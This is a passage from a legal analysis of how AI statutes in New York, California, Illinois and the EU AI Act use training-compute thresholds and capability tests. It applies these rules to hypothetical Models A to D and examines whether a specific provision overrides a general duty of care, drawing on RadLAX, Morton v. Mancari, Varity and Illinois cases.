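The amendment did widen the gap in one respect, by removing a rule on distillation. The first version had also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one above the threshold and spent more than $5 million on compute. That rule mainly affected leading companies' own smaller models. An outsider who copied a rival's abilities for $6 million would usually have escaped it, because a "large developer" had to have spent over $100 million on training frontier models. Neither version would have covered Model C, which was trained from scratch.

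The first version took effect, by its own terms, on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after signing. Eight days later the amendment moved the starting date to January 1, 2027, so the bar on risky deployment was in force for about a week at most. Law firms' summaries still mix up the versions. Cooley lists an annual audit and employee protections among the provisions the amendment removed, but the text Hochul signed in December had neither. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's $100 million cost test and 100-person harm figure as current, although the amendment had removed both.

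New York still forbids one kind of deployment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Compliance doesn't depend on the model's risk, and an official can check it in minutes. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may make rules to implement the act, including further reporting requirements.

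### What the Illinois audit tests

Illinois uses the same definitions and framework duty as California, but also requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include duties to write and follow a framework, publish model reports and avoid misleading statements about risk. This is narrower than the term "safety audits" in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the framework.

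Suppose a company's framework allows it to release any model that completes fewer than 80 percent of the tasks in a cyberattack test. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and withheld models that reached 80 percent. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether 80 percent was a sensible limit, or whether the safeguards would stop a determined criminal.

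Two requirements let the audit partly address whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before it deploys a model, so an auditor can report that the company skipped the review or did it carelessly. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company publicly claims that its safeguards block nearly all attempts at misuse, but its internal tests show that half of the attempts succeed, the auditor has found a probable violation unless the company made the claim reasonably and in good faith. The auditor has less to check when the company's published statements are vague.

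The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier-model safety and may see unredacted documents, though the company can require on-site review and limit note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as public companies do with their accountants. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could volunteer the view that the framework is too weak, but the audit provision does not require an opinion on that question.

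### Models A, B and D under the three laws

| | California, SB 53 | New York, signed in 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on deployment at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reach below 10^26 | Voluntary incident reports; some whistleblower protection | Some distilled models | None | Voluntary incident reports |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
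| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Model A, the cyberattack model at 8 × 10^25 operations, triggers no mandatory safety duty in any of the three states. Illinois protects whistleblowers, but its definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models, so a tester worried about Model A has less protection there than in California. The bans on misleading statements also cover only risks from frontier models. The developer could knowingly make the false claim that Model A is useless to hackers without breaking these bans, although it might well break consumer-protection or fraud law. New York's original act would have covered Model A only if the developer had distilled it from its own or a rival's model above the threshold and had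 spent over $100 million on training frontier models.

For Model B, the weak model at 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer must publish a full report in each state. It must also apply its framework, file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, undergo the Illinois audit. The framework can reduce this burden by requiring less work on weaker models. If Model B falls far short of every capability threshold the developer has set, the developer can record that result and apply no special mitigations. Most of the remaining cost is fixed, and a company with other frontier models would pay much of it anyway. If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, its routine duty for Model B would shrink to about a page of basic facts. The general language about risk therefore reduces the threshold's effect on Model B but cannot exempt the model from the law.

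Model D's developer knows that the model can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves. None of the three current laws clearly covers this danger, although all of them cover the model. Their lists of conduct do not include self-harm. A catastrophic risk also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and Model D's victims would probably be harmed one at a time. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave threats of comparable severity, but the current laws have no equivalent.

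New York's first version might have led to a different result. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it counted autonomous conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. If persuading someone to attempt suicide was such a crime, and the developer could foresee 100 deaths or serious injuries over the model's lifetime, the attorney general could have argued that releasing Model D created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even though the developer had met every paperwork requirement.

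Under the current laws, the state's best argument may be that the developer broke its own promises. If the company's published framework commits it to test for harmful persuasion and hold back a model that fails, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking that commitment. The company would respond that a frontier AI framework, as the acts define it, covers only catastrophic risk, and that anything else in the document is voluntary. A developer can avoid this dispute by leaving persuasion out of its framework.

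## How does the EU AI Act combine a number with a test of capability?

The EU AI Act makes capability the legal test and uses training compute of 10^25 operations as evidence that a model meets it. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, proof of what a model can do never changes whether the statute covers it. The drawback of the EU approach is uncertainty about whether a model meets the test when its capability and training compute suggest different answers.

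### Classification under Article 51

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended to July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A separate paragraph says that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities.

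The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with other models and sets no absolute level of danger. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen would fall outside it if the leading models were far more capable. The definition of systemic risk has the same limit, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Those risks must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

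The Act counts training compute more broadly than the American laws appear to. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) should generally count every operation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes operations used to generate artificial training text, even text the provider later discards, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate private training text, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text. Operations used to train the model that generated the text do not count, nor do those used for safety tests or failed experiments. A company that distils a stronger model can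 therefore leave out most of the compute that contributed to its own model's capabilities.

According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, Recital 111, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, describes the 10^25 compute threshold as an initial one that benchmarks should supplement. Article 51, as amended, still contains no benchmarks, so compute is the only measurable sign of high-impact capabilities in the Act.

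### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. That deadline often falls before the model exists. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life, because any further training it does also counts.

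With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has the burden of proof. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support where the provider has failed to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, so it classifies the model as having systemic risk if doubt remains. The guidelines word the test slightly differently, with the Commission asking whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. A provider might prefer that wording because it could cast obvious doubt on the presumption without disproving it.

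The most useful evidence is benchmark results, or a forecast of them based on smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. It will not accept safeguards as a reason for a model to leave the class, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk that somebody has to keep managing. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

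Model B, the weak model, used 2 × 10^26 operations, 20 times the Act's threshold. That counts heavily against it, but test scores well below those of the leading models should outweigh its compute, since the legal question is capability. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a company planning such a large run presumably hopes for a strong model and has no poor results to show when it notifies the European Commission. Read strictly, Article 52(2) allows arguments only "with its notification", but the Commission says in its answers to common questions that it may consider new information once that becomes available.

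The duties apply while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, Model B is no longer in the class from the day its provider is told. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much stronger. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it treats the duties as having applied since the model first met the condition.

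The word "exceptionally" makes sense only if most models above the threshold are among the most advanced. That assumption is already weak, since 33 models were over 10^25 by mid-2025 and tens more are expected. The more ordinary such models become, the less a compute total proves about any one of them. The burden on each provider nevertheless stays the same until the Commission changes the threshold, which it is reviewing.

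### Designation below the number

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists several of these, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or a substitute such as training cost, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can therefore designate a model even if its compute is low. The power exists for cases like Model C, which has abilities that match the best models but used only 6 × 10^24 operations.

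A provider whose model has been designated can ask for reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, but only for detailed reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The provider may then face a fine, and its duties apply from an earlier date.

| Route into the class | When the duties begin | Way out under Article 52 |
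|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | When the model meets the condition | The Commission accepts arguments made with the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment after six months, for new reasons |
| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the condition | No express procedure |

The Commission does not appear to have published any decision designating a model below 10^25, or the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given low priority to its rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing annex, but a power it has not visibly used gives limited protection against models like C, especially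 when an efficient developer can appear within months.

### Must Model C's provider notify?

The Act's wording seems to require notification based on capability even when a model is below the compute threshold. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Model C matches the most capable models, so it meets the condition once its provider can show this in tests. The European Commission's summary above Article 52 supports this reading because it lists "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as grounds for notification, though according to the same page the summaries have no legal force. The Act's structure also supports this reading, since the legislature had no need to make capability a separate condition if a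 model could enter the systemic-risk class only by exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations or by designation.

The European Commission reads the duty to notify more narrowly. In a footnote to its guidelines, it states that until it adopts further benchmarks, only exceeding 10^25 operations or substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities can trigger notification. It also states in its answers to common questions that providers below 10^25 "are not expected to notify" it or comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. Recital 112, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, supports this reading because it links notification to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", and only a measurable requirement such as compute leads to a presumption.

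A practical reason for the narrower reading is that a provider knows how many operations it has used but may not know whether its model matches the best, particularly when competitors keep their strongest models private. A two-week deadline, with a fine for missing it, suits an event whose date the provider can identify. Benchmarks would solve this problem, and the Commission is expected to supply them under Article 51.

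The literal reading is probably better, because the legislature wrote the condition in terms of capability, and a recital and a footnote in non-binding guidelines are weak grounds for narrowing it. In practice, however, Model C's provider can reasonably wait for a designation, because the Commission alone enforces these duties and would struggle to justify fining a company for following its published advice. The provider's duties to manage systemic risk would then start when the Commission informs it of the decision.

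Until then, some EU rules still apply to Model C. Its provider, like those of other general-purpose models, must keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. This includes test results, which might reveal how capable the model is. A provider that releases the model under a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from this requirement, but the AI Office can then download the model and test it. The provider may also volunteer for the safety commitments that apply to models with systemic risk.

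### Does an old model leave the class?

Suppose Model A is still on sale in 2029, when the leading models are far better at everything, including cyberattacks. It no longer matches the most advanced models, so under the definition it no longer has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission accepts part of this argument, since it expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time.

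But Model A's compute total will never fall, so the presumption continues. The guidelines call for comparing a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification", when Model A may have been among them. Article 52 lets providers seek reassessment of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII, but it does not mention models that entered the class through the presumption. A strict reader would infer that the legislature gave those models no way to leave the class. The provider would answer that it makes no sense to let a designated model leave but keep a presumed one in the class forever when both have fallen equally far behind.

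The European Commission says that its decision on a provider's arguments may set conditions for a future reassessment, and that it may consider information that arrives late. A provider that never contested the classification has less to rely on. An old model will most likely stay in the class until the Commission agrees to remove it.

Equally outdated models can be treated differently depending on when their providers notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If OpenAI still offers GPT-4 then, it could notify the Commission and at the same time argue that the model is years out of date. The text of Article 52 gives no such opportunity to a provider that notified on time for a leading model in late 2025, even once that model has fallen just as far behind.

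A new release can count as an old model, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, whatever name each release carries. If Model A's developer adds a year of reinforcement learning and sells the result as a new product, it is still Model A under the law, with more training operations and more ability. A release in late 2026 can therefore benefit from the extra time until August 2027 if the provider put an earlier version on the market before August 2025.

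Releasing older models from these duties saves work, but it is harder to justify where the danger does not fade. Model A will not become safer because newer models overtake it, and its help with cyberattacks will be about as useful to a criminal in 2029 as it is now, unless defences have improved. The earlier draft of California's SB 1047 had the opposite defect. It fixed its standard at 2024 performance, so a model that met the standard would have stayed covered however far it fell behind. The European Commission could still designate an outdated model if its impact were equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, which might cover a product with a great many users.

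### The duties in Article 55

According to the European Commission's summary, Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also adequately protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

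The duty to assess and mitigate risk is a general risk duty, but it applies only to models in the class. A lawyer cannot use it to reach a model that the Act has not classified, just as California's framework duty cannot reach beyond models that meet the 10^26 threshold. The Act differs from California's law in that its entry test depends on capability and it describes the risks more broadly. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers to address cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, models that escape human control, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical materials. A model that coaches a human hacker poses a cyber risk under the Act, whereas California's definition seems to require the model to act without meaningful oversight.

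Model D's developer knows that the model can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves. This looks like harmful manipulation, and the EU definition, unlike the American one, does not require 50 casualties in one incident. The developer's best defence is that systemic risks must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that much weaker models can also encourage self-harm. The Commission would reply that a more capable model is more persuasive and reaches more people. That reply is plausible but needs evidence, such as a test comparing Model D with weaker models on the same conversations.

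The amount of work required depends on the risk. The European Commission describes suitable measures as "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", and expects them to continue throughout the model's life, with fuller reviews at intervals and before important decisions. While awaiting an answer to its rebuttal, Model B's provider could justify lighter testing than Model A needs, but it could not justify doing none, because proportionality changes only how much work the duty requires.

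### How the Code of Practice scales the work

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, turns these duties into specific commitments. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not has to explain how its own methods are adequate, perhaps by comparing them with the Code line by line. Following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats this point and describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

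Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, illustrates the scaling. A provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. It must then give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. The Code leaves open how much is appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment using two general principles of EU law. Proportionality keeps a burden in line with its aim, and *effet utile* requires a reading that gives the provision practical effect. On this reading, Model B's provider could fill the roles with a smaller team than Model A's. But it could hardly assign assurance to someone without the time or access to check anything, since the role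 would then have no effect.

The Code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission has since been reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to requests about safety and security measures that it sent in late August. Not all of these companies necessarily have a model in the class, and a request does not imply a violation. But commitments written for a few very large companies need more adjustment for size when they apply to smaller ones, and for now companies must judge much of that themselves. Since August 2, 2026, a misjudgement can cost a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

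### The indicative figures in the guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform many tasks, without giving a number. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure reflects a typical model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Such a model would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

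A model's capabilities override the figure of 10^23 training operations in both directions. A speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify as a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe, while a versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 does qualify. The figure creates no legal presumption, so nobody has to formally rebut it.

The EU also uses a compute figure to decide when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the indicator is whether it used more than a third of the original training compute. If a company spent 3 × 10^25 operations improving Model A, the improved model might have no responsible developer in California. In the EU, the company would become the provider because it used more than a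 third of Model A's training compute, which is about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The Commission would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify it.

If the modifier of a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify Model A therefore exceeds the threshold if it cannot learn the original figure, but is well below it if it can. The indicator also misses important changes that need little computation, such as removing a model's safeguards, which can take very little training and greatly increase its danger. Under the guidelines, that could still be a significant change in systemic risk, although the European Commission's shorter explanation treats the one-third figure almost as a fixed limit.

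Neither figure binds a court. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. A company can therefore rely on them in dealing with the Commission and still lose if the Court reads the Act differently. The 10^25 threshold has more legal weight because it is in the Act itself.

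### Overlapping duties under Article 2(13)

The Digital Omnibus, in force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged but added an express rule for some overlaps elsewhere in the Act. The new Article 2(13) covers high-risk AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under certain EU product laws. It allows limits on particular duties under the Act, such as risk management, where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

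A more specific law displaces the Act only where it protects people equally well. Suppose a company makes software that reads heart scans, and medical-device law already requires a risk-management process as protective as the Act's. Article 2(13) would allow a limit on the duplicate duty. If device law covered injuries to patients but ignored a danger that the Act addresses, the company would still owe the Act's duty for that danger.

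The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by August 2, 2027. Until it does, a manufacturer probably cannot decide for itself that device law is enough. The rule also does not help providers of general-purpose models, since it covers only duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The providers of Models A to D could cite it as evidence of how the legislature thinks about overlap, but they could not use it to avoid Article 55.

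## Does a specific provision override a general one?

Article 2(13) gives the EU an express rule for some overlaps between laws. Where an American statute has no such rule, a court may apply the canon that a specific provision overrides a general one. Under the case law, the specific provision prevails only on matters it covers. The duties attached to a compute threshold do not cover a model below it, so the canon is unlikely to free that model's developer from a general duty of "reasonable care", even though "10^26 operations" looks far more specific.

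### Two reasons for the canon

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *RadLAX Gateway Hotel, LLC v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). Two companies had taken out a loan for a hotel project at Los Angeles airport. The lenders, whom Amalgamated Bank represented, held a lien, or security claim, on the property. By August 2009 the companies had run out of money and still owed more than $120 million. They filed for bankruptcy and proposed to auction the property free of the lien, with a starting bid of $47.5 million, and to repay the bank mainly from the proceeds.

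The bank wanted to "credit-bid", which means offsetting the debt against the purchase price instead of paying cash. It could then have taken the hotel if the other bids were too low, but the companies' auction rules required cash.

Bankruptcy law lets a court approve a plan over a secured lender's objection if the plan satisfies one of three clauses. Under clause (i), the lender keeps its lien and receives payments over time. Clause (ii) covers sales free of the lien and normally requires that the lender be allowed to credit-bid. Clause (iii) requires only that the lender receive the "indubitable equivalent" of its claim. The companies could not satisfy clause (ii), so they argued under clause (iii) that the cash from the auction would be equivalent.

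The Court ruled for the bank without dissent. Clause (ii) dealt with exactly this kind of sale, so a plan for such a sale had to satisfy it. Justice Scalia's opinion gives two reasons for the canon. The more familiar one is that it avoids contradiction by treating a specific provision as an exception when a general one forbids what it permits, or the reverse. The other is that it keeps a general provision from making a specific one pointless. If clause (iii) allowed cash-only auctions, no debtor would ever need to let a lender credit-bid under clause (ii).

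The Court added that the canon is "not an absolute rule" but a strong indication of meaning, which other features of the text can outweigh. For example, a legislature might state a general standard and then list procedures that always satisfy it, known as safe harbors. The specific procedures would still be useful because anyone who followed them could be certain of meeting the standard. But the Court thought a drafter would normally put the general standard before the safe harbors, whereas Congress had put the "indubitable equivalent" clause last.

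### A specific statute and a later general one

A 1934 U.S. act gave qualified Native Americans preference for jobs in the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 act banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. After the Bureau extended the preference to promotions, employees who were not Native American sued, and a lower court held that the 1972 act had implicitly repealed the preference. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a general statute does not nullify a specific one, whichever came first, unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

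The canon was only one of the Court's reasons. Congress had exempted similar preferences from its 1964 ban on discrimination by private employers, and three months after passing the 1972 act it created new preferences for Native Americans in teacher training. This evidence was strong enough that the Court could probably have reached the same result without the canon. The Court also said that courts' first duty is to give effect to both statutes when the two can coexist, unless the legislature has clearly said otherwise.

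If a state enacted a duty of care for all AI developers in 2028, its older rules for developers above the 10^26 threshold would probably remain in force under *Mancari*. Those developers would still have to file their reports, but the older rules would not exempt developers below the threshold from the new duty.

### A general remedy beside specific ones

In *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let workers rely on a general provision even though a more specific one covered the same kind of wrongdoing. Varity wanted to stop paying for some employees' benefits, so it persuaded about 1,500 of them to move to a new company by assuring them that their benefits were safe. The new company was insolvent from the day Varity created it, and the workers lost their nonpension benefits when it went into receivership at the end of its second year.

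The workers sued under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. One subsection dealt specifically with managers who breach their duties to a benefit plan but provided relief only for the plan as a whole. Another allowed "appropriate equitable relief" for any violation of the relevant part of the act. Varity argued that the specific remedy excluded the general one.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Breyer described the canon as a warning against using a general provision to undermine limits in a specific one, and he questioned whether Congress meant the plan's remedy as a limit. The majority saw the general subsection as a safety net for injuries that the rest of the section did not adequately remedy, and these workers had no other remedy.

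Justice Thomas replied in dissent that Congress had written a detailed scheme for exactly this kind of breach, and that the majority's reading made part of the specific remedy redundant. Scalia, who had joined that dissent, quoted it sixteen years later in *RadLAX* for the point that the canon has particular force where Congress has "deliberately targeted specific problems with specific solutions". A developer could therefore cite *RadLAX* to argue that a detailed AI statute excludes a general duty.

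*Varity* remains a serious obstacle to that argument. The hotel companies relied on a general provision to avoid a protection that the specific clause gave the bank, whereas Varity's workers relied on one to seek compensation for harm that the specific subsection left without a remedy. Someone injured with the help of Model A, which falls below the American threshold, would be in much the same position as the workers.

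### The state versions

California has enacted the canon as a statute, so judges cannot dismiss it as judicial custom. Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1859*, a particular provision is "paramount" to a general one when the two are inconsistent, but the same sentence first requires courts to pursue the legislature's intention. Section 1858 also requires judges to adopt, if possible, a reading that gives effect to every provision, so they should try to reconcile two provisions before choosing between them. The California Supreme Court (1986) applied the canon to "truly inconsistent" provisions in a case about rules for minors.

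California's *Civil Code § 3534*, enacted in 1872, puts the idea more loosely: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." In *Lambert Steel Co. v. Heller Financial, Inc.* (1993), the California Court of Appeal quoted a warning that this is "by no means a rule of universal application". For example, a general expression may govern where the legislature added the particular one for a separate purpose. A compute threshold might have such a purpose if the legislature included it only to decide who must file documents.

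New York lawyers often cite section 238 of McKinney's *Statutes* for the rule that a specific provision overrides a general one, but that section is commentary the legislature never enacted. The rule also appears in the state's case law. In *Cruz v. Gentner*, a dispute over bylaws, the court said that a general provision applies only where a particular one does not. Under *East End Trust Co. v. Otten*, a special rule in a later statute acts as an exception to an earlier general rule.

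The Illinois Supreme Court case *Harris v. Thompson* (2012) closely resembles the AI problem. James Harris had won damages in a negligence suit over a publicly owned emergency vehicle. Illinois's Tort Immunity Act protects public bodies and their drivers from negligence claims over emergency calls, but the state's Vehicle Code requires emergency drivers to show "due regard for the safety of all persons" (quoted in the Appellate Strategist's *negligence suits involving publicly owned emergency vehicles barred*, 2012). A lower court had found that the two statutes conflicted and held that the Vehicle Code prevailed because it was more specific.

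The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the award. It found no conflict because the two statutes had separate scopes. The Vehicle Code set a duty for public and private drivers, while the immunity protected only public ones. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Quick takes on Thursday's Illinois Supreme Court opinions* (2012), Justice Kilbride dissented, agreeing with the lower court that the Vehicle Code was more specific. "No conflict" is an odd description, since a court could not both award Harris damages for negligence and apply the immunity. The case shows that even when a court reads two statutes together, an express immunity can still defeat a claim for breach of a general duty.

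### The developer's argument

Suppose a criminal uses Model A's advice to shut down a hospital's network in California. The hospital sues the developer for negligence, relying on the state's general duty to take ordinary care. The developer points out that Model A is below the threshold in SB 53, and invokes the canon. Its argument has four premises:

1. The threshold and the duty of care conflict.
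2. The threshold is the more specific of the two.
3. Both govern the same matter.
4. Nothing in the text points the other way.

### Is there a conflict?

Model A's developer can obey both laws by taking care, so section 1858 and the approach in *Mancari* favour keeping both.

The developer has a better argument based on the other reason *RadLAX* gives for the canon, which is to keep a general provision from making a specific one pointless. If negligence law already applies to every developer, SB 53's threshold may seem to have no purpose. But the threshold still determines which developers must publish safety plans and reports even if nobody has been hurt, whereas negligence law compensates people after an injury.

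A different statute could make a specific provision redundant. Suppose section 3 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to test whether those models can help with pathogens, and section 9 requires every developer to test for every serious danger. If both sections require the same quality of testing and carry the same penalties, section 3 adds nothing. A court would then have a good reason to read section 9 more narrowly, perhaps as covering only dangers other than pathogens.

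### Which provision is more specific?

This is the hardest premise for the developer to establish in general, because a precise provision is not necessarily specific. The hotel companies in *RadLAX* argued that clause (ii) was no more specific than clause (iii), since the first protected lenders through a procedure and the second guaranteed them a certain value. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that specificity depends on the scope of the provisions, whatever kind of requirement they impose. For example, a 65-mile-an-hour limit on every road in a state is more precise than a duty to drive carefully past schools, but it is less specific because it covers more driving.

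SB 53's duties apply to far fewer models than a duty of care that everyone owes, so on this measure they are more specific. The comparison is harder if the open-ended duty concerns only one danger, as with a hypothetical statute requiring anyone who offers a model capable of expert help with cyberattacks to take reasonable care against misuse.

| What the provisions cover | SB 53's framework duty | Imagined cyberattack statute | Narrower provision |
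|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations, from large developers | Any model with the dangerous ability | Usually SB 53 |
| Dangers | Several types of catastrophic risk | Cyberattacks | Cyberattack statute |
| Required conduct | Write, publish and follow a plan on ten topics | Reasonable care against misuse | Depends on the level of detail that counts |

Neither provision fits entirely inside the other. The Court in *RadLAX* said that the canon can still apply in such cases, but it did not explain how to identify the specific provision when each is narrower in a different way. It did not need to, because it considered clause (ii) to be entirely within clause (iii).

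Illinois courts have disagreed over which of two provisions is more specific. One statute gave patients two years to sue for medical malpractice, while another gave people one year to sue local public bodies. Both applied to a patient suing a public hospital. In 1993 an appellate court applied the malpractice deadline as the more specific. In 1997 the Illinois Appellate Court took the opposite view in *Tosado v. Miller*, in suits involving Cook County Hospital. The 1993 decision gave priority to the kind of claim, and the 1997 decision to the kind of defendant. Both approaches are defensible, so a court that calls one provision "more specific" without saying more may not have explained why it gave priority to the claim or the defendant.

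For an AI developer, the equivalent choice is between how it trained its model and what the model can do. A judge would probably rely on compute if they thought the legislature cared most about certainty, or on the duty aimed at a particular danger if they thought it cared most about that danger.

### Do both provisions cover Model A?

Even if a court accepts that the threshold is more specific, the developer must still show that SB 53 governs Model A. Under *RadLAX*, the specific provision presumptively prevails when the conduct falls within the scope of both provisions. The opinion quotes *United States v. Chase* (1890), under which the general provision still governs cases outside the particular one. New York's version of the canon has the same limit. SB 53 imposes no framework or reporting duty for Model A, so under the canon the general duty of care still applies to it.

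The developer could answer that the legislature divided all foundation models into two groups when it defined frontier models, and deliberately left the smaller ones free of duties. This argument relies on the legislature's silence, so it needs separate evidence that the legislature meant to exclude other duties too.

The subject matter also differs. In SB 53's findings, California describes the act's aim as greater transparency and adds that safety will also depend on due care, which suggests that transparency and care are separate matters. The developer would reply that the act covers more than transparency, because it requires large developers to follow their own plans for reducing catastrophic risk. That argument has some force for a model above the threshold, but the act requires no such plan for Model A.

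The finding on due care doesn't help the hospital much either, because it refers only to frontier developers and frontier models. The hospital still has to rely on the duty in other law.

### Does the text point the other way?

SB 53 makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties" and provides that they do not relieve anyone of duties under other law. Under *RadLAX*, textual evidence of this kind can outweigh the canon. In California, the hospital can therefore answer the developer with this language even if a judge accepts the rest of the developer's argument.

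In a state without such a clause, the developer would still face competing canons. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* describes a presumption that Congress does not intend to change judge-made law, and judges developed most negligence law. A state court could apply the same reasoning to its own legislature. The service also notes that federal courts sometimes rank such a presumption above canons about wording.

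The hospital should therefore defeat the developer's argument from the canon, but it must still prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness contributed to the attack. An express immunity for developers below 10^26 operations would help the developer far more than the canon does. As *Harris* shows, a court can apply an immunity without first deciding which statute is more specific.

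### Why Model B is different

The developer of the harmless Model B wants to rely on proportional care to skip SB 53's framework and reports. The canon strongly supports applying the threshold here, because both the listed duties and the general language cover the model.

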